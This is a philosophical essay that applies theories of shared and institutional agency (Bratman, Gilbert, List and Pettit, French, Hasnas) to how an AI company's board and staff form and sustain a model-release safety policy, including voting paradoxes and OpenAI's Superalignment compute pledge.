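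If revenue and speed keep their ratio of five to three, a company will delay the release only if it gives safety more than about 50.5 per cent of the weight. A company that gave safety 45 per cent would still release the model at once. Outsiders who saw that release could conclude only that safety had too little weight to change this decision, not that it had none. They could infer more from a delay, which on these scores would mean that safety counted for over half.

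People who agree on the weights can still disagree about the scores. Under the second weights, a director who wants to launch only has to persuade the others at the meeting that releasing now deserves a 5 for safety instead of a 3. That raises the total for releasing now to 6.75, just above the total for waiting. Shared weights therefore offer little protection if the people who assign the safety scores also want the launch.

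Directors rarely do this arithmetic in real meetings, and Bratman's account doesn't require numbers. They can share a policy of treating safety as a serious consideration without fixing its exact weight. They can also rule some options out completely. If the model had passed T, the example policy would have ruled out "release now" regardless of the expected revenue.

The numbers also help with an objection in Szigeti's *Review of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Agency*. Szigeti doubts that rational individuals will automatically form a rational group, and cites Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three directors have no common weights and vote on the options two at a time. The first prefers releasing now, then releasing to vetted customers, then waiting. The second prefers vetted customers, then waiting, then releasing now. The third prefers waiting, then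 releasing now, then vetted customers, because they think a partial release brings most of the risk for little of the money. By two votes to one, the directors prefer releasing now to vetted customers, vetted customers to waiting, and waiting to releasing now, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. If the directors applied one set of weights to agreed scores, they would get a single ranking, although voting on the weights could cause the same problem.

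### Accepting as a body that safety matters

In *Shared Values, Social Unity, and Liberty* (2005), Gilbert holds that to have a value is to believe that something has a certain value, so to share a value is to share a belief. De Vecchi explains in *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue* (2015) that, on Gilbert's account, people share a value in the full sense when they are jointly committed to believe as a body that an item has that value. Each of them then has standing to hold the others to that commitment, as in Gilbert's other cases.

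Suppose a director votes for every delay that the safety scores support but tells new employees that the company's concern for safety is just for show. On Bratman's account, the director may be doing everything the shared policy requires, since the policy covers only what counts in joint decisions. Gilbert could say that the director has broken a commitment, because someone who believed that safety mattered wouldn't talk like that, and that colleagues are entitled to object even though no release has gone wrong.

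But a joint commitment to believe that safety is valuable doesn't determine how much safety counts against revenue, so both sets of weights in the example are compatible with it. As with the founders' policy, Bratman's account is better for predicting decisions and Gilbert's for explaining who may object to them. Butterfill (2025) argues that rival accounts of shared intention each correctly describe phenomena that the others can't. The same may be true of accounts of shared values.

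De Vecchi objects that Gilbert treats values like any other object of belief. On Gilbert's view, a joint commitment unites people whether it concerns a value, a rule or an ordinary fact, so values have no special role in holding a group together. De Vecchi prefers the view of the philosopher Max Scheler that people grasp values through feeling, and argues that values are easier to share the less people have to divide them up. A bonus pool has to be divided, so one team's gain is another's loss, whereas everyone can enjoy the safety of a model at once. The objection identifies a gap in Gilbert's account, though it doesn't refute her view of what a shared value is. A person can have the standing to rebuke a colleague and never use it, and staff who feel that safety matters are more likely to speak up.

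### Responsibility for a colleague's wrongdoing

Gilbert extended her approach to companies with an essay on collective values in *Corporate Misbehavior by Elite Decision-Makers*, a 2005 Brooklyn Law Review symposium. James Dempsey built on her work in *Moral Responsibility, Shared Values, and Corporate Culture* (2015), which defines a corporate culture as the intrinsic values (things valued for their own sake) that members share and that underpin the organisation's goals. Dempsey argues that when a culture predictably promotes wrongdoing, everyone who took part in it becomes partly responsible for the wrongs their colleagues commit.

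Suppose the staff of an AI company treat beating rivals as worthwhile in itself. They celebrate early launches and mock teams that ask for more time. An engineer then deletes a bad test result so that a model can ship. The engineer is the main culprit, but on Dempsey's account the colleagues who joined in the celebrations also bear some responsibility, even if they never saw the result, because they helped sustain values that made this kind of act likely.

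Predictability matters a great deal here. If the engineer had deleted the result to hide a personal mistake, the culture would have had little to do with it. It is also hard to say who has taken part. It would be unfair to blame an employee who joined last week, or one who has argued against the culture for years, as much as the managers who led the mockery. Speaking of a "degree" of responsibility allows for these differences but doesn't measure them.

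According to *Comment on Margaret Gilbert*, Gilbert analyses a group's own moral responsibility through joint commitments to believe certain things as a body, such as that what we are doing is reprehensible and that nobody is forcing us to do it. A company might be able to avoid this kind of responsibility by never letting the question come up. Dempsey's approach avoids this problem, because a culture can predictably lead to wrongdoing whether or not its members have ever acknowledged this together. The *Comment* also objects that people don't choose their families or ethnic groups in the way an agreement-based view of groups assumes. This objection is weaker for a company, because its staff applied for their jobs and can usually resign.

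### Caring staff and indifferent meetings

In the earlier example, a company's thousand employees all favour the rule about T and S, but its release checklist omits it. Suppose they also care about safety more generally, but the form for release meetings has boxes only for revenue, customer demand and launch date. On Bratman's account, the company doesn't value safety when it decides on releases, because its members have no shared policy of giving safety weight in those decisions.

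That seems the right verdict, but the staff's concern for safety can still make a difference. Engineers may fix dangerous flaws before they come up at the meeting, so the company's models could be safer than its decisions would suggest. The company could also change quickly, since probably nobody would object if somebody proposed adding a box for safety to the form.

At another company, nobody cares about safety. The chief executive thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction. However, an insurer will cover the company only if safety counts for 60 per cent of every release decision, so the directors adopt that weight together and apply it scrupulously. Applying it to the scores in the earlier table leads them to wait eight weeks.

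Bratman's account implies that this company values safety. Many people would say that it values insurance instead, and safety wouldn't be part of its culture in Dempsey's sense, because its members value it only as a means. Part of this disagreement is about the word "value", but the members' motives also affect what they do later. If the insurer drops the condition, the directors lose their only reason to keep the policy. If a model does something alarming that the form doesn't cover, a tester who cares about safety will report it, but one who doesn't may not. An outsider worried about the next release should prefer this company, but over five years the company whose staff care about safety might be safer, provided that someone fixes its form.

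### Mission statements and computing power

Outsiders can rarely attend release meetings, so they have to infer how much weight a company gives each consideration from other evidence. A mission statement is the easiest to find and among the weakest. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. An executive could cite this to justify launching early, because more people would benefit sooner, or to justify waiting. Xiromeriti distinguishes deliberation from mere conversation. When a student assembly debates democratic reforms beyond its authority, its conclusion commits it to nothing. A staff workshop on company values likewise commits the company to nothing if no later decision draws on it. If managers cite the mission when they refuse a launch, it has become part of how the company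 deliberates, but the evidence for that is the refusals rather than the statement itself.

A company's allocation of people, time and computing power is better evidence of how much weight it gives safety, because these are scarce. Chips that run safety experiments can't train the next product at the same time. Spending is still an imperfect measure of weight, since a cheap test may prevent more harm than an expensive research programme. A company could also count all its research on making models follow instructions more reliably as safety spending, even though that research improves the product too. And it could fund a large safety team but ignore the team's findings when deciding whether to release a model.

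OpenAI made an unusually specific promise of this kind in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it announced a new team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to study how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under control. The company said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

The words "to date" tied the promised amount to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would equal 2 per cent of the new total. The wording also did not specify how the company would spread the amount over the four years.

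Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Later that month, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* reported that the team had never come close to receiving 20 per cent, and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These accounts came largely from people who sympathised with the team. Managers also turn down weak proposals, so a refused request doesn't prove that the company gave the research no weight. But repeated refusals while the team was far below its promised share suggest that the company gave the research much less weight than it had announced.

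That summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the commitment as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety efforts across the company. The original announcement had also expected many teams to contribute, but to the problem of controlling superintelligent systems. "Safety efforts" could include routine product work, such as filtering harmful requests, which OpenAI would have to pay for anyway. But Altman's version didn't limit the total to what the company had secured by July 2023, so it could amount to far more computing power. The original four-year period ends in July 2027. To show that it had kept the promise, OpenAI would need to publish how much computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, how much it had since given to this research, and which projects it had counted.

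## How a company can reach judgments of its own

Bratman and Gilbert both explain a company's policy through intentions or commitments that particular people share. An explanation of this kind becomes harder as a company grows. Other philosophers start from the organisation. In 1979, the American philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can intend things because it has an internal decision structure, meaning a chart of roles and levels of authority, together with rules for recognising which decisions count as the corporation's own.

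Suppose a tester at an AI company records that a model has passed T, a safety manager reports that S isn't ready, and the release manager refuses to sign. The tester wants to finish the job and go home, the safety manager fears an attack, and the release manager fears being fired. On French's view, the decision structure combines these acts into one, so the company has held back the model because of its policy, even if none of the three cares about the policy.

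Hasnas's sceptical survey of the debate, *Where is Felix Cohen When We Need Him?* (2010), traces how French's argument changed. French at first treated a company's policies as its beliefs and desires. Michael Keeley objected that a decision structure can show which behaviour belongs to an organisation without showing that the organisation intended it. French later conceded that companies don't believe or desire anything in the normal sense, but argued that to intend something is to plan it, which companies plainly do. Manuel Velasquez replied that procedures can't turn a metaphorical intention into a real one, because a real intention belongs to a conscious mind. French's later position resembles Bratman's account of individual intention, and it survives this reply only if planning doesn't require consciousness.

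A decision structure could also lead a company to decide both that a model is safe and that it isn't. If the company acted on both decisions, nobody could rely on its policy. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have tried to explain how a group's judgments can be consistent with each other.

### What a group needs to be an agent

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) describes an agent as having states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and a capacity to pursue those goals based on what it represents. A fairly simple system can meet these conditions. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) gives the example of a small robot that scans a table and sets fallen bottles upright. The robot counts as an agent because it adjusts its movements to each bottle's size, shape and position.

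Pettit identifies four elements that let a group work in this way, and a fifth that follows from them, the capacity to make commitments to others. The first is flexibility. People on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but they aren't a group agent. Nothing about how the group is organised determines what they would have done had they been hiking and found the child on a crumbling cliff. A company, by contrast, has procedures for situations it hasn't met yet. If an AI company that has only made chatbots builds a model that runs laboratory equipment, its procedures should determine who decides how T applies.

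The members must also go along with what the group requires of them, which Pettit calls acquiescence. Unlike ants, which sustain a colony by reflex, people have to play their parts knowingly. They needn't do so willingly, and Pettit allows that someone may work for a company only because the alternative is starvation. This requires much less than Gilbert's joint commitment. The tester who measures T only for the salary meets the requirement, as long as the tester understands that the work contributes to what the company does.

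People who acquiesce need something to follow. Drawing on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, Pettit answers that the members can authorise a voice, most simply that of one spokesperson, to state the group's goals and judgments. These statements create the group's attitudes rather than report existing ones. If the chief executive has this authority and declares that the company regards a model as too dangerous to release, that becomes the company's judgment, because the staff have accepted that they will act on such declarations. The chief executive could decide every case personally or set a routine and step in only when it fails.

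Pettit thinks this arrangement may create a powerful individual with many helpers instead of a group agent. The company would have no judgment about T apart from the chief executive's. Most organisations therefore build a voice from the views of several people. Hobbes thought they could do this by majority vote, but majority voting can produce judgments that no agent could act on.

### Three directors vote on a release

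Suppose three directors, A, B and C, decide on releases under a stricter rule than the example policy. They will release a model if and only if it is below the danger threshold (p) and its safeguards work (q). A accepts both claims, B accepts only p, and C accepts only q.

| Director | Below the threshold (p)? | Safeguards work (q)? | Release (p and q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
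| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority's aren't. The board judges, by two votes to one each time, that the model is below the threshold, that its safeguards work, and that it fails a rule that requires only those two things. Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Their votes can follow the same pattern as the directors'.

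The directors could vote only on the premises, p and q, and let the rule determine the outcome. The model would then ship although two of the three think it shouldn't. If they instead voted only on the conclusion, the model wouldn't ship, but the board couldn't give a reason that most of its members accept, and the engineers wouldn't know whether to make the model less capable or repair the safeguards.

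Under this rule, voting on the conclusion is always at least as cautious as voting on the premises, because any majority that accepts "p and q" must also accept p and accept q. But it can also make the board more likely to block a model that should be released. Suppose each director judges each question correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If the model is below the threshold but its safeguards don't work, the board will wrongly release it about 9.3 per cent of the time by voting on the premises and 6.9 per cent by voting on the conclusion. If the model meets both conditions, the board will release it about 80 per cent of the time by voting on the premises, but only 70 per cent by voting on the conclusion.

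The example policy reverses the comparison, since it permits a release if the model is below T *or* S is in place. Suppose A thinks another model is below T but S doesn't work, B thinks it has passed T but S works, and C thinks it has passed T and S doesn't work. A and B would permit the release, so a vote on the conclusion would allow it. But most of the board thinks the model has passed T, and most thinks S doesn't work, so a vote on the premises would stop it. Which voting method is safer therefore depends on how the company's rule is worded.

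Whoever writes the agenda can exploit these differences. Suppose the stricter rule applies again, and the safeguards consist of a filter and a monitoring system. A now thinks the model is above the threshold, B thinks the filter fails, and C thinks the monitoring fails, so all three oppose the release. If the chair asks whether the safeguards as a whole work, B and C say no and the board blocks the release. If the chair asks about the filter and the monitoring separately, every premise passes by two votes to one, and the model is released even though the entire board opposes it. List and Pettit give a similar example in which employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would be effective and that the loss of pay is bearable, but every employee opposes the sacrifice.

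Directors can also misstate their views. In the table, B opposes the release only because of the safeguards. If the board votes on the premises, B can stop the release by falsely claiming to believe the model is above the threshold, which leaves A as the only vote for p. B would gain nothing from this lie if the board voted on the conclusion.

### Why a better voting rule won't solve the problem

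List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of at least two people who judge at least two separate claims, p and q, along with "p and q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (they accept either a claim or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (they accept any claim under consideration that follows from what they accept). No procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments will also have these three properties while meeting all of the following conditions:

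- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of views that such people could hold.
- Anonymity: the result depends on which views people hold, regardless of who holds them.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The votes in the table are enough to prove this for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of votes for a claim matters, and that the same number must have the same effect for every claim. Two directors accept p, two accept q, and two accept that "p and q" is false. If two votes are enough, the board accepts all of these claims and contradicts itself. If two votes aren't enough, the board can't accept that "p and q" is false, so completeness requires it to accept "p and q". It must then accept p, which follows from "p and q",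 but p also has only two votes.

A company can avoid the impossibility result by giving up one of the conditions. It gives up anonymity if it lets one director or an outside expert decide, and systematicity if it votes on premises and derives the conclusion. If it gives up completeness by accepting only what the directors agree on unanimously, and holds back any model whose status is undecided, a single director could block every launch. List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that limiting the domain, the combinations of views members may hold, also works. Majority voting is consistent if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. No such order exists for A, B and C. Discussion might change their views enough to create one, but a company can't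 count on it.

### Taking a straw vote and checking it

Pettit proposes that the group treat its votes as provisional and check them against one another. The directors vote for p and adopt it. They vote for q, find it compatible with p, and adopt it too. They then vote against releasing the model, see that this judgment conflicts with the other two, and discuss which of the three to give up.

The directors may decide that the model is above the threshold after all, that the safeguards don't work, or that they should release the model. Either of the first two decisions would hold the model back. Whichever they choose, the board endorses a claim that most directors voted against. Pettit therefore says that members construct the group's voice instead of borrowing it from a person or a formula. A separate committee could also do the check, or a committee could draw up the consistent sets of judgments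 and let the members choose among them.

The repair works only if the directors are willing to reopen earlier votes. If they treat those votes as final, the order in which they vote can decide the outcome, as in Condorcet's paradox. Voting on p and then q commits them to a release, whereas voting on p and then on the release commits them to rejecting q. They may also fail to agree on a repair, in which case Pettit says the group fails and might have to dissolve. A company could avoid this by holding back the model until the board resolves the conflict, but a director who wants the model held back would then have little reason to compromise.

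Conflicts can also build up over months. List and Pettit imagine a political party that in January promises lower taxes, in June promises more defence spending, and in September must decide whether to cut other spending. An AI company might set T at one meeting, approve a test for it at another, and several months later consider a model that the test flags as dangerous. Different people may attend each meeting, and each decision may look reasonable on its own. Somebody has to keep a record of the earlier judgments and have the authority to make the directors address a contradiction.

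### Whether the company has a mind of its own

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group with purposes will face the discursive dilemma and will have to impose reason on its judgments as a group. A group that does so forms judgments in response to evidence and acts on them, as a person does. It can also reach a conclusion that every member rejects, as in the case of the filter and the monitoring system, so we can't treat its judgment as a summary of theirs. Pettit concludes that such a group has a mind of its own. He asks only whether the group works as agents do, so his conclusion doesn't imply that it is conscious.

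List strengthens the argument that attributing aims to organisations helps to explain their behaviour. He claims that we can't explain some of that behaviour any other way. Economists treat firms as agents that pursue profit, and scholars of international relations treat states similarly. If our best explanations require an assumption, he argues, we have a provisional reason to believe it.

Critics deny that the assumption is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that a group may be consistent just because each member intends to keep it consistent. The three directors who repair their votes know what they are doing and why, so their own minds seem enough to explain the consistency. Ludwig's analysis of sentences about groups also avoids an extra agent. He takes "We held back the model" to mean roughly that there was one event of holding back the model and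 that each of us was an agent of it. This works well for the three directors, but it is harder to apply to "The company held back the model", since most of the staff may have had nothing to do with the decision.

Moen (2023) argues in *Eliminating Group Agency* that List and Pettit overlook how members vote strategically to control their groups. B's lie is an example. The minutes record that the company thinks the model is above the threshold. An observer who took this to be the company's belief would expect the model to stay in the laboratory until new tests showed it was less dangerous. But if engineers repair the safeguards, B will vote honestly on p, and the company will change its judgment about the threshold without any new evidence. Anyone who knew what B wanted could have predicted this. Moen notes that List and Pettit rely on an account of agency based on interpretation, so it matters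 to their case whether treating the group as an agent makes its behaviour easier to understand.

List accepts that members of a group agent may have deep disagreements and power struggles, but says these don't count against its agency as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does overall. Pettit, responding to Moen in a footnote, adds that members remain ultimately in charge of a group with a mind of its own. Neither reply shows that we need a group mind to explain B's vote, but both are more persuasive about what happens afterwards. Once the minutes record the model as above the threshold, the security team may restrict access to its weights and the sales team may cancel a demonstration, although most of the board doesn't believe the model is above it. We can therefore use the board's decision to predict what thousands of employees will do, even though we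 would need to study the individual directors to predict the next vote.

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the conditions List and Pettit consider neither describe how groups form judgments nor set standards they ought to meet. If so, the theorem is weak evidence that real organisations commonly have minds of their own. But a company's judgments can differ from its members' without any voting paradox. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, describe a chemical manufacturer, Acme, that is committed to the environment but gives priority to its commitments to profit and production. When these conflict, directors who care about the environment may still vote to drop the environmental commitment, because they see their job as working out what follows from Acme's priorities. Subordinates may also discard greener options before the board sees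 them.

A reductionist can accept all this and say that Acme's priorities exist only because people keep acting on them. Björnsson and Hess reply that a person's decisions likewise depend on events in the brain, and the person still makes them. The comparison is imperfect because directors, unlike brain cells, can resign or leak documents. But whichever side is right about minds, an AI company can hold a safety policy provided that its procedures produce consistent judgments and its staff act on them. On Bratman's rival account, institutions can have intentions without such a mind.

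### Blaming the company

French at first claimed that corporations are full moral persons, with the usual rights and duties. Thomas Donaldson asked whether they should then have the right to vote, and French retreated to the more modest claim that a company can be morally responsible if it can act intentionally, make rational decisions, and respond to criticism by changing harmful behaviour.

Pettit's *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* sets similar conditions. The company must face a choice that matters, be able to judge the options by common standards, and be able to act on its judgment. He considers two excuses a company might offer. If it says it can't judge right and wrong, it needs the concepts it claims to lack in order to make that excuse. If it says it has no means of policing its employees, it can usually acquire the means. An AI company that had never measured T might offer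 this second excuse after its first dangerous release, but not after several more.

Some philosophers think a responsible agent must also be capable of guilt. In another of Björnsson and Hess's examples, Acme learns that a new production line has polluted a river. Its board formally accepts responsibility, and the company reprimands managers, pays for a clean-up and changes its practices, even though many employees think Acme did nothing wrong. Björnsson and Hess argue that this response serves the same function as guilt. Acme may have a standing policy of making amends whether or not it benefits, so the response need not be a publicity exercise.

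LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, discusses a 2015 meeting at which seven Mitsubishi executives apologised to James Murphy, an American whom the company had forced to work in a copper mine as a prisoner of war in 1944 and 1945. Murphy said he "wasn't expecting so much feeling to be put into it". That feeling came from the executives, which is awkward for the view that the company itself must have it. But they were apologising for what Mitsubishi had done seventy years earlier, which makes little sense if only individuals can be responsible for it.

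Hasnas rejects the search for conditions that a company must meet, because he thinks "company" is only a convenient name for a changing network of people. He would ask what blaming a company achieves. He says blame that doesn't license punishment is harmless shorthand for claims about how the company's structure affects its staff and what its managers ought to do, but punishment falls on shareholders, employees and customers who did nothing wrong. His main example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which prosecutors indicted over the conduct of a handful of employees. Some 85,000 people lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction. Hasnas accepts that such punishment can deter wrongdoing, but compares it to punishing parents for their teenagers' crimes.

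This is a strong argument against penalties that destroy a company, but it is less convincing as an argument that blame without punishment makes no practical difference. Suppose an AI company releases an unprotected model that harms people, then replaces its whole leadership. The new executives have done nothing wrong, but the victims can still ask them for an explanation, compensation and a better release procedure, because the company is the same one that caused the harm. Hasnas could say that the new managers are obliged to provide these things, but he would have to mention the company's past conduct to explain why.

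Pettit argues that we can blame a company without letting guilty individuals hide behind it. In his view, the company is responsible for procedures that made the harm possible or likely, and individuals are responsible for what they did in their roles. He also argues against blaming only individuals, because employees often have reasonable excuses, such as poor information or fear of losing their jobs. If we accepted those excuses and never blamed the company, people could set up companies to do harm with relative impunity. French and Patricia Werhane went further, claiming that a company sometimes bears responsibility that cannot be redistributed to individuals even in principle. Garrett (1989) calls this the thesis of unredistributable corporate moral responsibility.

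The release that all three directors opposed looks like a case of this kind. If it causes harm, each director can truthfully say that they were against it and answered every question honestly. But the chair may have split the safeguards question on purpose, and the directors could have objected when they saw that the votes were leading to a release. The company's responsibility for using such a procedure doesn't excuse any of them, or a release manager who knew that the monitoring had failed and signed because the board had voted.

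## How rules of procedure give an institution its intentions

Pettit's straw vote lets three directors keep their board's judgments consistent, but a company also needs thousands of people to treat the board's decision as settled. In *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), Bratman tries to explain how this happens without a group mind or an intention that the whole staff shares. He builds on his earlier work on individual plans and small-scale shared intention, and adds an account of social rules from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

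In *Bratman on institutional agency*, Brown (2025) describes two positions that Bratman wants to avoid. One explains an institution's intentions using only personal plans and the kind of intention that two people share when they sing a duet. It doesn't account well for staff turnover or for employees who don't share the company's aims. The other attributes plans directly to the institution without constructing them from anyone's intentions. Bratman agrees that institutions really intend things, but he wants to show what their intentions consist of.

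### From habits to rules

Suppose the engineers at an AI company usually eat lunch at noon, and managers usually get the evaluation team's signature before they release a model. Nobody minds if an engineer eats at two, but colleagues object and expect an explanation if a manager releases a model without the signature. On Hart's account, getting the signature is a social rule, while eating at noon is only a habit. A social rule has an external aspect, which is the regular behaviour, and an internal aspect, which is that people treat this behaviour as a standard and criticise themselves and others for falling short of it.

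Bratman explains the internal aspect through shared policies. The people who treat the signature as a standard share a policy that everyone will get it. In *Shared and Institutional Agency*, a review of Bratman's book, Roth (2023) says this makes their criticism of one another fundamentally a demand for coherence. A manager who shares the policy and skips the signature has acted against their own plan. Colleagues can point this out without first proving that the rule is good, so even a morally bankrupt institution can have rules in this sense.

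Hart also described rules about other rules, such as the rule that determines what counts as valid law. Bratman's rules of procedure are of this kind. "Models that pass T must have S" is an ordinary rule. "The release committee decides by majority vote whether S is in place" is a rule of procedure, because it determines whose decision counts as the company's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* explains that some of these rules give particular people authority, which a shared policy doesn't do by itself, and that a few of them can unify a very large number of ordinary rules.

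On Bratman's account, a company needs a web of consistent, connected procedures, but no master rule that governs all the others. At a pharmaceutical company, for example, a procedure for deciding what to produce may connect with one for deciding what to advertise because both decisions concern penicillin. At the AI company, the evaluation team settles whether a model has passed T, the safeguards team settles whether S works, and the release committee relies on both findings. If the committee also ran its own test for T, and no rule determined whose result prevailed, the company might have no settled view about whether a model was dangerous.

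### Decisions that work as intentions

Suppose the release committee adopts the example policy in March by four votes to three. Bratman calls this result an output of the rule of procedure, and he counts it as the company's intention if it guides later planning as a person's intention does. For example, a manager should start hiring people to test for T, and the sales team should cancel an April launch. If the secretary records the vote but nobody hires a tester or cancels anything, the company does not have the intention.

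Bratman's full definition, as Brown reports it, is stricter. An output must be consistent with the institution's other outputs or be permitted by an authorised rule for resolving conflicts. It must also tend to shape what people later think and do. It can't do that if they disagree too much about the relevant facts and means, unless something compensates for the disagreement. Suppose the security staff take S to mean a filter that has survived expert attacks, but the product staff take it to mean a warning on the screen. Both groups could follow the policy sincerely while preparing for different releases. A written definition of S, or a person with the authority to define it, would solve the problem.

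The three members who lost the vote needn't intend what the company now intends. The four who won needn't share an intention either, since some may have voted for the policy as a favour to a colleague. *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions*, Bratman's chapter summarising the theory, confirms that an institutional intention requires no matching shared intention. This makes the policy more stable than it was among the five founders, where one person's change of mind could unsettle everyone else's intention.

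Philosophers disagree about whether the output is really an *intention*. Ludwig follows the philosopher Donald Davidson in holding that an agent can have intentions only if it has many other connected attitudes, and he says that a committee's mind may be "quite empty except for a handful of thoughts". List and Pettit accept the requirement but think some groups meet it. In *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, a review of Ludwig's book, Bratman suggests that the requirement may apply to human beings but not to every agent. If so, a company's intentions would differ in kind from a person's.

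Roth remains doubtful. A state's role may distinguish an intention from a belief within one person's mind, but it doesn't follow that a social pattern with a similar role is a mental state at all. Bratman can reply that the employees who carry out the decision have many connected attitudes between them. People who rely on the policy can perhaps leave open whether the company has a mental state, since they mainly need the committee's vote to affect hiring and launches. But the company has few connected attitudes of its own, and this causes more practical trouble when we ask why it acted or what it knew.

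### Kernel and penumbra

In Bratman's account, only some of the people who follow a rule need to share the policy behind it. These people form the rule's kernel, and they intend that others in the kernel comply as well. The penumbra consists of people who comply for other reasons, such as pay, fear of sanctions, or the convenience of doing what everyone else does. Bratman calls their compliance "kernel-induced" because the people in the kernel create those reasons.

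Shapiro poses the problem of hired house painters who don't care whether the house gets painted, and of judges who serve only for the pay. Bratman replies that such people can take part in a rule if others have set up incentives or a legitimate authority, and they respond as those others expect and intend. He thinks Ludwig's theory handles these cases badly. Ludwig proposes that a corporation's members are its shareholders, and that its actions are its members' actions. On that view, if an AI company held back a model, its shareholders would be holding it back, and a release manager who owned no shares would not be among them.

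Suppose nine people form the kernel of the AI company's release procedure: the chief executive, the head of safety and the seven members of the committee. The testers follow the procedure because it is their job, and the sales staff follow it because they lose their bonus if they promise a model the committee hasn't approved. A contractor fills in the release form because the software won't upload a model without it. The testers, sales staff and contractor don't need to care about T or S. If a broken server delays a launch, the delay may protect the public as well as one made under the rule, but it isn't a case of following the rule, because nobody in the kernel brought it about.

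The safety policy would stand even if all nine people came to dislike it, as long as they treated the March vote as decisive until the committee voted again. But even nine people enthusiastic about safety wouldn't give the company a reliable policy if each ignored the committee and acted on a personal view of the danger.

Hart requires only that "some at least" treat the behaviour as a standard, which sets no minimum size for a kernel. One person can't share a policy, so if only the head of safety still accepts the procedure, it has no kernel in Bratman's sense, although the head of safety might enforce it alone for a while. With two or more people, power matters more than numbers, because the kernel is too small once its members can no longer give anyone else a reason to comply. Two executives who control releases and promotions can make thousands of employees comply, but two hundred junior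 researchers who share the policy may have little effect if they can't delay a launch or penalize in any way those who break it.

Outsiders, and even employees, may not notice when this happens. Suppose the head of safety resigns, and the chief executive and the committee stop caring whether anyone follows the procedure. The testers go on testing because they wrongly assume their bosses would punish them for stopping. Then a manager with a valuable launch skips the test, nothing happens, and everyone learns that the policy is only a document, as it arguably had been for months. The company's response to the last expensive violation is therefore better evidence of a kernel than many routine forms.

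Roth asks whether Bratman needs the kernel at all. A head of safety who promises a customer an unprotected model contradicts a policy they share with the rest of the kernel, while a salesperson in the penumbra who makes the same promise has only foolishly risked a bonus. Much of an institution runs on incentives like that bonus, so a simpler theory might use them to explain everything. Bratman could answer that somebody has to maintain the sanctions, and that we can't explain everyone's compliance by sanctions from someone else. But the executives might each enforce the rule only because they fear the other executives, and then the company would have a working procedure that nobody was committed to.

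### When the founders leave

People leave companies, so Bratman also needs to explain how a rule outlasts its first kernel. Roth calls Bratman's answer Lockean, after John Locke's view that a person persists through connections of consciousness over time. On this view, an institution persists when successive groups, which may overlap, hold similar sets of rules and the similarity has a causal explanation. The earlier rules may also be meant for later members, who are then in the penumbra of those rules while forming the kernel of their own.

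Roth worries that this gives the earlier generation no real authority over the later one. Members of a kernel can criticise each other for incoherence because they share an intention, and for Bratman a shared intention belongs to particular people. Suppose everyone who adopted the safety policy in 2024 has left by 2029, and the new executives decide to ignore it. The founders can tell them this is dangerous, but can't accuse them of abandoning a plan they all shared. If the new executives keep the policy, it binds them because they have adopted a similar one themselves. Roth suggests they may be coping with the founders' institution instead of participating in it, though he allows that this could be a realistic picture of how generations conflict.

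The rules of procedure give the policy some protection. New executives who accept that the committee's past decisions stand until the committee changes them will be inconsistent if they ignore the policy, even though none of them voted for it. To end it, they will have to propose a repeal, and somebody at the meeting may object. This protects the policy against neglect but not against a majority that wants to end it, and only if the newcomers accept the procedure. They are more likely to accept it if they arrive one at a time, among colleagues who already treat the committee's votes as binding, than if the whole kernel leaves in the same month.

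### Intending something for no reason

Bratman thinks an institution can intend something without having any reason of its own, whereas a person who intends something can usually say why. His example is a medical-supply company that decides, through its procedure, to send supplies to a certain country. Some of its staff want to reduce suffering, and others want to keep promises to donors, comply with the law or support the local government. The company may never need to decide which of these was its reason.

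An AI company could adopt the example policy in the same way. One director might support it for fear of an attack and another for fear of lawsuits, while the minutes record only the rule about T and S. Leaving out the reasons makes it easier to agree but can make the rule harder to interpret. Suppose S is expensive, and an executive proposes that a contract making customers liable for any harm should count as an adequate safeguard. The director who feared lawsuits finds this acceptable, but the one who feared an attack thinks it defeats the purpose of the rule. The company has no purpose of its own that could settle the question, so the answer will depend on who is on the board that day.

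The philosopher Frank Hindriks, in *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism* (2023), proposes that if institutions can act for no reason at all, a morally accountable one will avoid doing so. This is sensible advice for a safety policy, because someone harmed by a release can fairly ask the company why it thought the safeguard was good enough. If the company can only list what various directors had in mind, there is no reason of the company's own for the injured person to challenge or for the company to correct.

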